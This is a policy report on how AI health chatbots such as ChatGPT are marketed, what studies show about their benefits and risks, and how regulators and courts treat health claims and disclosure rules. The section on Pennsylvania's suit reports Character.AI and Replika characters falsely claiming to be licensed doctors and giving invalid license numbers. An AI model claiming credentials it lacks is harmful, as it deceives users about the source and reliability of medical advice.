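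The study was about mental well-being, so its categories may not fit a chatbot that reads blood tests. It also can't settle whether the law should require balance, since none of its four comparisons is subject to the fair-balance rule. The experts disagreed about how to weigh the results. Most of those from medicine and health policy would accept severe harm to a few users in return for large benefits to many, as doctors do with lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Several ethicists and designers were uneasy about that. Disclosure suits the first view better because it lets people decide whether to take the risk, but it doesn't help those who are then harmed.

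### Evidence that chatbots help

Balance also requires describing the benefits accurately, and some of the evidence for them is good. The most favorable comes from OpenAI's June 2026 comparison with physician-written answers, in which GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher overall, missed fewer warning signs, and more often asked for context when it needed to. That is hard to reconcile with the CARE-Bench result, although the two evaluations used different cases and OpenAI chose the ones in its own.

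The largest study with real patients is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom checker built on the company's Gemini models. For 517 people who reported a diagnosis from a health care provider, clinicians read each person's conversation with the AI and wrote their own lists of possible illnesses. The odds that the list included the reported diagnosis were about two and a half times as high for the AI as for the clinicians.

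The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they couldn't examine the patients or ask their own questions, and Google didn't measure whether anyone's health improved. But the study shows that a chatbot can get useful information from ordinary people, which Bean's participants often failed to provide. The versions that interviewed users before giving a diagnosis were about 28% more accurate than the one that, like most consumer chatbots, let users lead the conversation.

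ChatGPT Health may have moved partway toward this. In August 2026, Pu's team found that 91% of its answers included a request for more information, compared with 54% when they used the same model through the programming interface. Its answers still averaged 373 words, so it evidently gave advice before the user replied.

Medical training helps too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 participants, students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students presumably knew enough to recognize a good suggestion, but Bean's participants often didn't.

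Only one of these experiments, *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed people into a doctor's office. A large hospital in China offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who had booked online with participating doctors in June and early July 2025. A start-up had built the chatbot on a widely used language model, which the study doesn't name. Across 11,666 visits, the offer reduced the share that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on users was probably several times larger.

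The chatbot's advice followed the same pattern. When it mentioned antibiotics, it added a caution 88% of the time, but it recommended tests without any caution in 94.5% of the replies that discussed them. Chen and colleagues think this reflects developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a bad drug than over an unnecessary test. The caution about antibiotics could also be sensible in a country where doctors overprescribe them.

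It is unclear whether patients were better off. Those offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but the difference was only marginally significant, and they might have gone elsewhere. They also said they were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though few patients answered the survey.

If ChatGPT has the same tendency, some successes like Bannon's may come from a general habit of recommending tests rather than from skill at spotting illness.

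### The cost of discouraging people

A risk statement would do harm if it scared people away from a useful chatbot. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT fills gaps in American health care. It reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours and that people who live more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital send over 580,000 health messages a week.

Both figures are less impressive than they sound. OpenAI defines clinic hours as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., so 15 of every 24 hours, or 62.5%, fall outside them. ChatGPT receives billions of health messages a week worldwide, and Americans in remote areas send well under 0.1% of them. Still, some people have nobody else to ask at 2 a.m., and DeVerna's team notes that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of advice for people without access to care.

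If a balance statement discourages someone from using a chatbot, what she loses depends on what she does instead. If she calls a nurse, she may be better off. If she searches the web, Bean's results suggest she would have lost little by giving up GPT-4o, but she might lose more by giving up a newer model that interviews her properly. If she does nothing, she could miss a warning that would have sent her to the hospital. No study has measured which of these people a balance statement would deter.

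The best way to limit this drawback is to tell people how to use the chatbot well, just as a drug label might include an instruction to take a pill with food. Bean's and Breda's results both suggest telling users to describe every symptom and answer the chatbot's questions, which might even make the product more useful.

### A draft balance statement

A statement on a page like Bannon's might read as follows. The notes in parentheses show which figures exist.

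> ChatGPT can explain symptoms and suggest questions for your doctor. It sometimes suggests an illness that doctors have missed, but we don't know how often. It can also tell you to wait when you need urgent care. In one test of high-risk breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 did this in 4 of 50 answers. If you have trouble breathing or chest pain, you should call 911 before you ask ChatGPT. If you are thinking about suicide, you should call 988. ChatGPT may also lead you to have tests you don't need, but we don't know how often. No study has shown whether people who use it end up healthier. It does worse when you leave out symptoms or don't answer its questions.

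OpenAI would probably prefer to cite Ashley Alexander's claim that its models recognize emergencies more than 99% of the time. The figure of 4 in 50 is better for this purpose because anyone can check its source. But it covers only breathing problems, and with only 50 answers the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 19%. OpenAI has also released newer models since then.

| What a reader would want to know | Does a figure exist? | Closest evidence |
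|---|---|---|
| How often ChatGPT understates urgency | Yes, from narrow tests | ChatGPT-5.5: 4 of 50 answers on high-risk breathing problems. ChatGPT Health, early 2026: 33 of 64 answers on asthma and ketoacidosis, in a disputed format |
| How often it overstates urgency | Yes, from narrow tests | ChatGPT-5.5: 8 of 150 answers on breathing problems. ChatGPT Health, early 2026: 83 of 128 answers on nonurgent cases |
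| How often its health answers contain factual errors in ordinary use | OpenAI tracks possible errors but hasn't published the rate | A 71% fall over two months in 2026, from an unknown starting point |
| How often users reach the right conclusion | Only for older models | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+: users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases |
| How often it finds an illness that doctors missed | No | Patient stories |
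| How many needless tests it prompts for each useful one | No | A different chatbot in China, 2025: tests at 2.7 more visits per 100, with no count of how many were useful |
| Whether its users end up healthier | No | None for ChatGPT |

OpenAI could fill one of these gaps immediately by publishing the error rate it already tracks. Filling the last three rows would require studies of patients, which would take longer but are feasible. Chen and colleagues randomized more than 12,000 appointments in about a month and got most of their results from the hospital's ordinary records.

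## How regulators and courts have dealt with health claims for apps and AI

OpenAI publishes stories like Lauren Bannon's although nobody has measured how often ChatGPT finds illnesses that doctors miss. Regulators have challenged several smaller companies for advertising health software on similarly weak evidence. These cases have usually ended in a settlement and a modest payment.

Some of the cases below challenge a company's marketing, and others challenge what its chatbot told users. A fair-balance rule would govern only marketing, so the marketing cases are the better guide to what the rule would add.

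| Case | Who acted | What the case attacks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelApp and Mole Detective, 2015 | FTC | Marketing | Settled, except for a default judgment against one company |
| Lumosity, 2016 | FTC | Marketing | Settled |
| HeHealth, 2024 | FTC staff | Marketing, with questions about privacy | Closed without a finding |
| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Texas | Marketing | Five-year agreement, which Texas can end early |
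| NextMed, 2025 | FTC | Marketing and billing | Final order |
| Character.AI, 2026 | Pennsylvania | The chatbot's answers | No reported ruling; the company is bankrupt |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | A Florida pastor | The chatbot's answers | No reported ruling |

### Melanoma apps and brain games

In 2011 Health Discovery Corporation began selling MelApp, a $1.99 phone app for checking moles. The user photographed a mole and entered some details, and the app rated the risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as low, medium or high. A rival app, Mole Detective, worked similarly and sold for up to $4.99. In February 2015 the FTC alleged that the sellers of both apps had claimed, without adequate evidence, that the apps could accurately assess melanoma risk, even at an early stage. The FTC also alleged that Health Discovery had claimed that science had proven MelApp's accuracy.

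Health Discovery and Kristi Kimball, the developer of Mole Detective, both settled. The settlements barred them from claiming that an app detects melanoma unless they had "human clinical testing of the device." Testing the software only on old photographs presumably would not qualify. A similar order would keep OpenAI from using its June comparison of written answers to support a claim about diagnosis.

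Health Discovery paid $17,963, the price of about 9,000 downloads, and Kimball and her company paid $3,930. Avrom Lasarow, who had taken over the marketing of Mole Detective, did not settle until August 2015. He agreed to a judgment of $58,623, which the FTC suspended because he couldn't pay.

The commissioners disagreed about what the advertisements implied. According to the Benton Institute's *FTC fines marketers of two apps that claim to detect melanoma*, both apps included a suggestion that users with real concerns see a doctor, but FTC official Mary Engle said the overall impression was that people could use the apps for diagnosis. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted against the cases. In a dissent quoted in Happi's *FTC Cracks Down on Melanoma Detection Apps* (2015), she wrote that there was "little reason to think" consumers expected the apps to match a dermatologist, and that the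 ads never claimed to replace a dermatologist's exam.

If MelApp promised only a rough indication of whether to see a doctor, fairly modest evidence might have been enough to support the claim. Ohlhausen lost each vote 4 to 1, but the main defendants settled, so no judge ruled on the question after hearing both sides.

OpenAI could use Ohlhausen's argument to defend the Bannon article. The argument would be harder to apply to Ashley Alexander's phrase "better than clinician level," because the marketers of the melanoma apps avoided comparing them to clinicians.

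Lumos Labs made much bolder claims for Lumosity, a set of 40 brain-training games that cost from $14.95 a month to $299.95 for life. In January 2016 the FTC alleged that the company had promised the games would improve performance at work and school, protect against dementia, and reduce cognitive impairment from strokes, brain injuries or chemotherapy, and had claimed that studies proved these benefits. The company bought search ads on hundreds of terms related to memory and Alzheimer's disease, which would have shown its claims to people already worried about dementia.

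The company had some evidence, but the FTC explained in a post for businesses that higher scores might show only that a person "got better at playing the game."

Lumos Labs had also gathered some of its testimonials through contests, with prizes that included an iPad, a lifetime subscription and a trip to San Francisco, and allegedly hadn't told readers. The prizes were a material connection even if the testimonials were sincere, so the FTC didn't need to allege that the customers were lying.

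Lumos Labs' settlement with the FTC included a $50 million judgment, but the FTC suspended all but $2 million because of the company's finances. Lumos Labs also had to tell subscribers on automatic renewal about the case and give them a way to cancel. It can't make further claims about health or everyday performance without competent and reliable scientific evidence.

### Accuracy figures for medical AI

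HeHealth's case is the closest the FTC has come to judging an AI company's claim of medical skill. In March 2024 the start-up launched Calmara, an app it marketed heavily to women. A user uploaded a photograph of her partner's penis, and the AI looked for signs of sexually transmitted infections. The app then returned "Clear!" or "Hold!!!", with a disclaimer that the partner might still have an infection, as The 19th (2024) reported.

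HeHealth advertised accuracy of up to 94.4% for more than ten conditions. In a letter to the company that July, staff at the FTC (2024) listed several problems with the evidence:

- Some of the images used to train and test the AI came from people who had never had a diagnostic test, so nobody had confirmed whether they were infected.
- The researchers had measured performance on relatively few images.
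- Four of the study's five authors worked for HeHealth or were its paid consultants.
- The AI looked for visible marks, so it would probably do much worse on people who had an infection but no symptoms.
- The study covered four infections, not ten.

These problems suggest questions the FTC might ask about Alexander's 99% figure for recognizing emergencies, such as who decided which cases were emergencies, how many cases there were, and how closely they resembled what frightened people type. OpenAI ran the evaluations itself. That wouldn't disqualify them, but the FTC staff clearly thought it relevant who had paid for HeHealth's study.

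The inquiry was unusually quick. On June 10 the FTC demanded HeHealth's evidence, and the next day it sent formal notice that unsupported health claims are illegal and could lead to fines. By July 11 HeHealth had agreed to shut down Calmara and a related app, delete users' data and refund customers who hadn't received what they paid for. HeHealth paid no fine, and the staff closed the inquiry, partly because the app had few American users. The staff said this did not decide whether HeHealth had broken the law.

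That approach worked on a small company that was willing to abandon its product. OpenAI would be far less likely to withdraw ChatGPT's health features over a letter, but it might well agree to change a sentence in an article.

Two months later, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI presents as fact. Both limits are equal, so a hospital would learn nothing from the second figure unless it knew how Pieces defined "critical" and "severe."

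Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the figures Pieces used in its marketing were probably inaccurate and could have deceived hospitals. The settlement requires Pieces to clearly define the metrics it uses in advertising, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Pieces must also tell customers about its products' limitations and known misuses that could lead to harm.

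The second requirement comes closer to fair balance than anything in the FTC's cases, because Pieces has to disclose risks even if leaving them out of an advertisement wouldn't mislead anyone. But the disclosures go in customer documentation and don't have to appear beside the company's claims. Hospitals can also assign staff to read such documents, while most people asking ChatGPT about a rash won't read them.

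Texas law allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing. The company denies wrongdoing and says its stated error rate was accurate. It told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that Texas can cancel it on request after one year.

A requirement to define metrics would improve some of OpenAI's claims, but not enough. OpenAI would have to explain what it counted as a flagged factual problem, but it could still leave out the starting rate behind the 71% fall it reported.

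### NextMed's average and its invented patients

The FTC's case against NextMed shows how the agency currently treats testimonials for online health services, though the company didn't sell AI. It sold memberships that gave people access to clinicians who could prescribe weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy and Ozempic. It advertised that members lost an average of 53 pounds, or 23% of their body weight.

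In July 2025 the FTC alleged that NextMed had no support for that average. According to the complaint, as described by the law firm Kelley Drye in *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing*, the company didn't know what its members weighed when they joined, which drugs they took or for how long, so it couldn't calculate how much they had lost.

The FTC also alleged that NextMed used testimonials from hired writers, employees and relatives who had used neither the program nor the drugs, and that its before-and-after photographs showed people who had never been customers. It further alleged that NextMed offered Amazon gift cards to customers who changed or removed bad reviews.

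NextMed and its two principals agreed to pay $150,000, which the FTC expected to use for refunds. They must now have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about average or typical results, and they must disclose unexpected ties to the people who endorse them. They may not seek reviews only from customers likely to leave positive ones.

Like NextMed, OpenAI probably doesn't know what results its users typically get. The case against NextMed was easy because the company published a specific average and allegedly invented patients. The FTC would find it harder to challenge a true story about an unusual patient in an article that gives no average, because it would first have to prove that readers took the story as typical.

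The order may also make the FTC's demands for evidence easier to meet. Kelley Drye points out that it was the first FTC action with a count about health or weight-loss claims under Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in 2025. Unlike the melanoma settlements, the order doesn't prescribe a type of study, so NextMed can use any objective research that experts in the field accept as reliable. If the FTC applied that standard to chatbots, an AI company might more easily support an accuracy claim without a clinical trial.

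### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

Pennsylvania has instead treated a chatbot's answers as the unlicensed practice of medicine. On May 1, 2026, it sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create chatbot "characters" for other people to talk to.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the service for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it he felt sad, empty and tired, and Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It then claimed to have a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid license number. Users had interacted with Emilie about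 45,500 times by mid-April.

Pennsylvania's legal theory is simple. State law lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof of injury, so the state doesn't have to show that an advertisement misled a significant minority of consumers, or even that Emilie harmed anyone. Whether a license number is valid is also a matter of fact rather than interpretation.

According to the law firm Dechert, Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers, so users can't reasonably claim to have relied on them. That is a fair point about obviously fictional characters, but it is less persuasive about one that discusses a user's real symptoms and insists, when the user checks, that it has a license.

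In *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*, the reporter Jaxon White (2026) repeated the state's experiment on other popular role-playing and companion services. Chatbots on five of them, including Replika and Talkie, gave false Pennsylvania license numbers. The Replika character first said it couldn't give medical advice, but it gave a number after White told it that it was a doctor. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

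Pennsylvania's theory would be hard to use against OpenAI's patient stories. ChatGPT helped Bannon without being presented as a doctor, and her story appeals partly because the help didn't come from one.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, before any reported ruling in the Pennsylvania case. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They want any buyer to remove characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers and to stop making misleading claims about safety, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. The notice isn't a lawsuit or an objection to a sale. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to the court's approval.

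In their notice, the states also allege that the company marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment while knowing that it posed serious risks, and they cite a suit that Kentucky filed in January. This allegation concerns claims about safety, not claims that the chatbots were good at medicine.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, targets the same kind of impersonation. It forbids companies to use terms or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing an AI's health advice. The law covers both a product's advertising and its behavior, and the state's professional licensing boards can enforce it. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. A character such as Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" seems an obvious target.

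AB 489 would do little about the marketing of ChatGPT. Neither "ChatGPT Health" nor Bannon's story implies that a licensed person is writing the answers, and "better than clinician level" implies that one isn't. A company can comply with AB 489 while claiming that its software outperforms every doctor in California, as long as it doesn't claim that the software is a doctor. Ordinary advertising law would determine whether the company has enough evidence for its claim.

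New York's Senate passed a chatbot bill in May 2026. Dechert reports that under the bill, operators could not escape liability with a disclaimer telling users that they were talking to a machine, and the attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day. The bill was then waiting for a vote in the Assembly.

### Private suits against OpenAI

The July 2026 suit over delayed care for a pulmonary embolism also challenges a chatbot's answers. The plaintiff, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in a California state court and alleges that ChatGPT often mixed medical advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Other suits against OpenAI followed, including a mental-health case in September and one by the Wan family in October.

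A person who sues over bad advice generally has to show that it caused an injury. The pastor's lawyers will probably need to show that he would have gone to the hospital sooner without ChatGPT, and that earlier treatment would have helped. Neither is easy to prove when someone made the decision at home. But his saved conversations could be better evidence than most patients have of what a doctor told them.

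OpenAI's marketing could still matter in such a case. The company publishes Julian Millikan's story, in which ChatGPT urged a man with clots in his leg and lungs to return to the emergency room. A plaintiff with the same illness could use that story to argue that OpenAI encouraged people to trust ChatGPT in this kind of emergency. OpenAI could answer that the plaintiff never read the story, or that it had told him in its disclaimers not to use ChatGPT for diagnosis.

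Even if the pastor won, a court could compensate him without deciding whether any advertisement was deceptive. OpenAI might then add warnings to avoid further suits, but it would be free to choose their wording and placement.

### No case yet over a leading chatbot's health marketing

As of early December 2026, neither the FTC nor any state appears to have sued or settled with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic over how they market chatbots for health. The FDA's letters about health software have also gone to smaller companies.

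Texas has come closest to such a case. In August 2025, Paxton opened an investigation into Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI, accusing them of misleadingly marketing chatbots as mental health tools. The next month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders were for an industry study and did not accuse any of the companies of wrongdoing.

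The lack of public FTC action over OpenAI's patient stories does not mean that regulators have examined and approved them. FTC investigations are usually confidential and often slow. MelApp had been on sale for about four years when the FTC announced its case, and NextMed had been selling its programs for more than three. OpenAI published the Bannon article in February 2026, so even if the FTC had objected immediately, the public might not know yet.

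### What limits enforcement

The FTC has lost much of its power to make companies pay. It used to ask federal judges to order refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section doesn't allow them. The agency then relied more on its own administrative process, in which an FTC judge hears the case. According to Debevoise's *FTC Developments Impacting Healthcare Enforcement and False Advertising Challenges* (2026), a second court has now restricted that process.

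In March 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled in *Intuit v. FTC* that the FTC can't use its in-house process for deceptive advertising cases. The court reasoned that such cases resemble traditional fraud claims, which belong in ordinary federal courts. The ruling binds only that region, but a company can appeal an FTC order in any region where it does business, as Intuit did despite being based in California. OpenAI could presumably do the same, so the FTC would be taking a risk by bringing an in-house case against it.

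In federal court, the FTC can still get an order to stop a deceptive claim, but to get money it usually needs a second law, such as the one on online subscriptions. It can use that law against a company like NextMed, which allegedly hid its fees. A misleading patient story, however, doesn't violate that law just because some readers later pay for ChatGPT. Refunds would also do little for the many people who use ChatGPT for free.

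Fines are more promising. The FTC says a company can owe civil penalties if it knowingly continues a practice after receiving a notice that the practice is illegal. FTC staff sent HeHealth such a notice for that reason, and sending OpenAI the same notice would cost almost nothing. A company that breaks an existing order also risks a fine for each violation, up to $53,088 under the NextMed order, so the orders can do more than the payments in these cases suggest. Still, the melanoma, Lumosity and NextMed settlements brought in only about $2.2 million altogether, nearly all of it from Lumos Labs.

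Politics may also make the FTC more cautious about acting against AI companies. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review its earlier investigations and orders and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation." That December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. The agency decided that its complaint hadn't shown a violation of the law.

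The Rytr decision has limited bearing on health marketing because the FTC had accused Rytr of giving other people a means to deceive, not of lying about its own product. A case about OpenAI's patient stories would be a traditional deception case, in which the FTC accuses a seller of making a claim it can't support. The FTC made the NextMed order final in the same month that it released Rytr. Kelley Drye expects the agency to keep bringing traditional deception cases while using its powers in fewer novel ways.

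The agencies also have few people for the work. In May 2025 Ferguson told Congress that he planned to reduce the FTC to about 1,100 employees, who handle mergers and monopolies as well as advertising for most of the economy. The commission has five seats, but only two commissioners voted on the final NextMed order. Pennsylvania's task force on AI and unlicensed practice has 12 members, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Alleging AI Chatbot Unlawfully Presented Itself as Licensed*. Character.AI users can create new characters much faster than 12 people can check them.

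Competitors could fill some of the gap, since federal law lets companies sue each other for false advertising. Debevoise notes that such suits are less common and harder to win than FTC cases. AI companies also have a reason not to sue each other, because a court that required clinical trials from OpenAI might next require them from the company that sued.

The FTC's new Healthcare Task Force is the best sign of more enforcement. Ferguson announced it on March 20, 2026, the same day as the *Intuit* ruling. It brings together the agency's competition, consumer protection, economics, policy and technology staff, who must meet at least monthly and report to the chairman every quarter. Debevoise expects it to lead to more investigations, including into health claims and testimonials.

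But the cases Debevoise describes as likely priorities concern drug prices, mergers, patents, health insurance, private data and weight-loss programs. None concerns a chatbot's medical skill. The task force could start by asking OpenAI for the evidence behind two or three claims, as the staff did with HeHealth.

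## The regulatory options compared

Regulators could use existing laws more, or lawmakers could write new ones for the marketing of health chatbots. Either way, the First Amendment limits what the government can stop OpenAI from saying about Lauren Bannon and what it can make the company add.

### What free-speech law permits

Courts judge most laws about speech by one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) compare in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*:

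- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that control the content of speech, including laws that make people say something. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- The *Central Hudson* test (1980) applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The government's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary.
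- The *Zauderer* test (1985) applies to laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. The law must be reasonably related to a substantial interest, and it can't be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

In *Zauderer*, an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no fees, without saying that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. A rule requiring OpenAI to state ChatGPT's limits beside Bannon's story would work in much the same way.

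Courts would probably treat OpenAI's Bannon article as commercial speech despite its "Article" label, though OpenAI might argue that it is educational and deserves full protection. In close cases, courts ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. These factors come from *Bolger* (1983), in which the Supreme Court treated a condom maker's pamphlets as commercial speech even though they also informed readers about venereal disease. The Bannon article is about one product, which OpenAI sells.

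*Central Hudson* protects only advertising that is lawful and not misleading. In the leading case on health claims, *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed with the FTC that POM Wonderful's advertising was deceptive. The company had claimed that its pomegranate juice products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. It had promoted a small, favorable heart study without mentioning two later, larger studies with contrary results.

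The court also let the FTC require at least one randomized trial before POM made any more disease claims, but it rejected the FTC's demand for two trials in every case. The two-trial rule would have kept consumers from hearing about even a large, flawless trial that had convinced every expert.

POM had objected that trials cost too much. The court replied that a company can make a health claim with weaker evidence if it adds an "effective disclaimer" about the limits of its research. So OpenAI wouldn't necessarily need a trial to tell Bannon's story. But most of the disclaimers Hastak and Mazis tested were ineffective, so OpenAI would probably have to write a much better one.

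The government has less freedom to write the disclaimer itself. California required unlicensed pregnancy centers to disclose, on site and in all their advertising, that they had no state license and no licensed medical provider. The statement was short and true, like "ChatGPT is not a doctor." The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. California had shown only a hypothetical harm, and it had dictated exact words to a narrow group of speakers regardless of what their advertisements said. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed 29 extra words in as many as 13 languages.

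A law that put one government-written warning on every chatbot advertisement would repeat most of these mistakes. Lawmakers would do better to cover anyone who makes a particular kind of health claim and let each company choose its wording. They would also need evidence that the claims mislead people. An experiment that measured what readers conclude from the Bannon article would be useful in court and in policy debates.

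The size of a required disclosure can also be a legal problem. San Francisco required health warnings to fill at least 20% of certain advertisements for sugary drinks. In *Am. Beverage Ass'n v. City & Cty. of San Francisco* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the ordinance was probably unconstitutional because the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work. A fair-balance rule requiring comparable prominence would be open to the same challenge unless the regulator could show that a smaller statement would not work.

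The Supreme Court said in *NIFLA* that it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible," but judges disagree about which warnings this covers. Tushnet (2019) explains that Judge Sandra Ikuta took it to protect only warnings with a long history, while the opposing view is that it also protects accurate new ones. Ikuta's reading would not protect a new warning about chatbots.

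### What counts as factual and uncontroversial

How courts define "uncontroversial" matters a great deal for AI. Under one common definition, a statement is uncontroversial if nobody disputes its truth in good faith on scientific grounds and it isn't part of a current political or moral debate. In *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California warning that the weedkiller glyphosate is "known to cause cancer." The panel considered calling something carcinogenic controversial without a strong scientific consensus. It also found the word "known" misleading because it had a legal meaning that shoppers wouldn't recognize.

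The same appeals court had earlier upheld a notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose people to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more skeptical of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works.

By these standards, "AI health advice is dangerous" would almost certainly fail. "ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers in a test of high-risk breathing problems" has a much better chance, because it reports a result without generalizing from it. The ChatGPT Health figure of 33 missed emergencies in 64 responses is accurate but harder to use, because researchers dispute the test's format and OpenAI could call the figure misleading if it appeared without an explanation of that dispute.

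The statement "No study has measured how often ChatGPT finds illnesses that doctors have missed" is factual as long as it remains true. "Call 911 before you ask ChatGPT" is advice, so a cautious lawmaker might instead require a statement that chest pain can need emergency care.

Nobody disputes the statement "ChatGPT can make mistakes," but if it doesn't change what readers believe, the government would struggle to show under *Central Hudson* that requiring it directly advances any interest.

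It is unclear which First Amendment test a court would apply to an AI disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He wrote that there was "nothing political" about a consumer wanting to know whether a developer had trained its model on certain medical data, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

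Bernal considered the disclosures commercial speech but used the stricter *Central Hudson* test, partly because the law wasn't correcting misleading advertisements. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. California told the appeals court in July that the disclosures were "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A rule about health advertising would be easier to defend than AB 2013 because it would address misleading advertisements, the problem for which the Supreme Court devised the *Zauderer* test.

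Colorado's experience is less encouraging. The state required social media companies to tell minors how the platforms affect their brains and health. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). Judge William Martínez reasoned that the warnings were not advertisements, did not refer to a particular product, and gave the companies no economic benefit.

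His last reason would cover nearly every product warning, since companies rarely profit from telling customers about a product's dangers. On appeal, Colorado (2026) argues that product warnings are commercial speech and that a warning can be factual even when the research is unsettled. Forty-three states and the District of Columbia support the state, according to Curley's *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law* (2026). Minnesota's warning labels face a similar challenge, as Grande reports in *Tech Group Aims To Halt Minn. Social Media Warning Mandate* (2026).

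Even if Colorado loses, a balance rule for chatbots could survive. Colorado made platforms speak whether or not they had said anything about health, whereas a balance rule would require OpenAI to add information only if it chose to advertise ChatGPT's medical abilities.

### Enforcing the existing law

The FTC could bring more cases under existing law and issue guidance on how that law applies to AI health testimonials. Neither step would require Congress to act, and states could use their own consumer laws, as Texas did against Pieces Technologies. Enforcement would still depend on an advertisement being misleading.

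The guidance could use an example close to the Bannon article, in which a patient says a chatbot named a disease her doctors had missed. FTC staff would explain what readers are likely to conclude and what evidence the company needs. OpenAI would probably have to stop crediting ChatGPT with finding cancer. It would also have to support the implied claim about missed illnesses, or say what people in Bannon's position can generally expect.

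The FTC is already willing to infer promises from AI marketing. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. The statement quotes the companies' marketing as evidence that they have promised reliable answers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). If general claims about helpful answers imply accuracy, a story about ChatGPT saving a patient's life should also imply something about medical accuracy.

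Keith Fentonmiller objects in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026) that the proposal treats a developer's editorial choices as deception and doesn't identify a single deceived consumer. This is a serious objection to regulating what chatbots say, but it has little force against regulating what companies say about them. Fentonmiller himself approves of the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional. Ashley Alexander's phrase "better than clinician level" is a stronger claim than DoNotPay's.

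This option would cost small developers little, since they already need evidence for their claims. A start-up that can't afford a clinical trial can advertise something more modest, such as help preparing questions for a doctor. Companies could evade the rules by making their claims vague enough to argue about, or by betting that the FTC won't bring a case.

That bet has worked so far for the leading chatbot companies, and critics could reasonably doubt that more guidance would change much. But guidance costs little to issue, and a company that ignored an example resembling its own website would find it harder to claim it didn't know the rules. Readers still wouldn't get a full account of the risks, because the law doesn't require one.

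### A disclosure rule triggered by health claims

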